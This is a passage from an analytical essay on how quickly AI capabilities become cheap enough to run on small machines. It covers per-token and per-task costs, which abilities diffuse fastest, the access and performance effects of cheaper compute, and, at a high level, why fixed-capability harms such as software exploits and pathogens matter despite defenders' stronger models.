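Epoch AI estimated that the average number of tokens in reasoning models' answers was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. If the price per token falls tenfold in a year and answers grow fivefold, the cost of an answer only halves. The cost of a successful answer also depends on how often the model succeeds. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, not counting the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

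AISI has some of the few figures for both quantities. The table uses AISI's estimates of the cost of 100 million tokens and its average cost for short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Per 100 million tokens | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

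DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but only 45 times cheaper per task, so it probably used more tokens to do the same work. GLM-5.2's price advantage was larger per task than per token. In both cases, the finished work became much cheaper within four or five months of the closed model's release.

These figures support the optimistic view only for tasks that a cheaper model already does reliably. When it fails a task, spending more on tokens may not help. On the 32-step attack, AISI gave every model up to 100 million tokens per run, and GLM-5.2 still stopped well short of the end. Advertised prices also depend on profit margins and how fully a data centre uses its chips, so they are only a rough guide to what the same work would require at home.

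### Which abilities moved fastest

Hardware needs fell most for reasoning tasks with short, checkable answers. VibeThinker-3B's results in contest mathematics are an extreme case, and the gains on graduate science questions by models of a fixed size are further evidence of this.

Models that run on one graphics card lagged further in people's preferences between answers, by about a year. Open-weight models also lagged on long tasks, at least in hacking, but the ones AISI tested need a server, so its result doesn't show how small a model can be and still carry out a long plan. The lag in visual reasoning has not been unusually long. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test about assembling IKEA furniture, where the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

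The ability to recall rare facts has moved least to smaller machines. Abilities that need little stored knowledge and whose results can be checked quickly have behaved most like chess and Go. This pattern is consistent with the differences between games and general work.

### Fixed bars and rivals

A chess program that can beat Kasparov as he played in 1997 will always be able to, so a phone that can run one has caught up in every sense that matters to most players. Programs that play each other have no fixed standard to reach. The version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol in 2016 was no weaker a year later, but it lost 100–0 to AlphaGo Zero.

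Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper compute and better algorithms. Through the access effect, a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more people can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given investment buys more performance over time, so those who spend the most also improve.

Suppose a model's performance is log₁₀(dollars spent on training × efficiency), and efficiency starts at 1 and rises tenfold a year. A large company spends $100 million on each model, a smaller one $1 million and an individual $10,000. Some dangerous or valuable ability appears when performance reaches 9.

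| Year | Large company | Smaller company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The price of reaching a performance of 9 falls from $1 billion to $10,000 in five years, which is the access effect. Over the same period, the individual's performance rises from 4 to 9 on the same budget, which is the performance effect. But the large company has reached 13 by then, so its lead is still 4. If it had also raised its spending tenfold, its lead would be 5.

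A small system's value then depends on the work it does. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading and law as fields where a slight advantage over a competitor can bring most of the reward. A trading program that was the best in the world in 2024 may lose money in 2026, even if the computer is free. Other jobs have a practical ceiling. For example, a system that recognises a fixed set of voice commands gains almost nothing from more ability once it hears them all correctly. If performance in the example had a ceiling of 10, the individual would catch up completely in year 6.

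The example leaves out open-weight models. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only models they trained themselves, then point out that a company can release a model's parameters or a thief can steal them. Anyone who gets a copy pays nothing for training and needs only the hardware to run it. The relevant delays are then the few months before a comparable open-weight model appears and the further time before one fits on a machine the person owns.

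Some harms require only a fixed level of capability, so a small system that reaches that level can be dangerous even if defenders have a stronger one. A pathogen that a weak system helped to design makes people just as ill if a better system exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about proteins, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to create. They add that some dangerous tools may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

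In computer security, the capability needed for an attack stays the same until the software is updated. An October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A defender's stronger model doesn't protect users who haven't updated, but the attacks stop working once they do. Defenders can therefore use the lag between closed and open-weight models, which AISI describes as preparation time, to find and repair flaws. Human biology isn't updated in this way, so a lag of a few months, or even a year, gives much less protection against pathogens.
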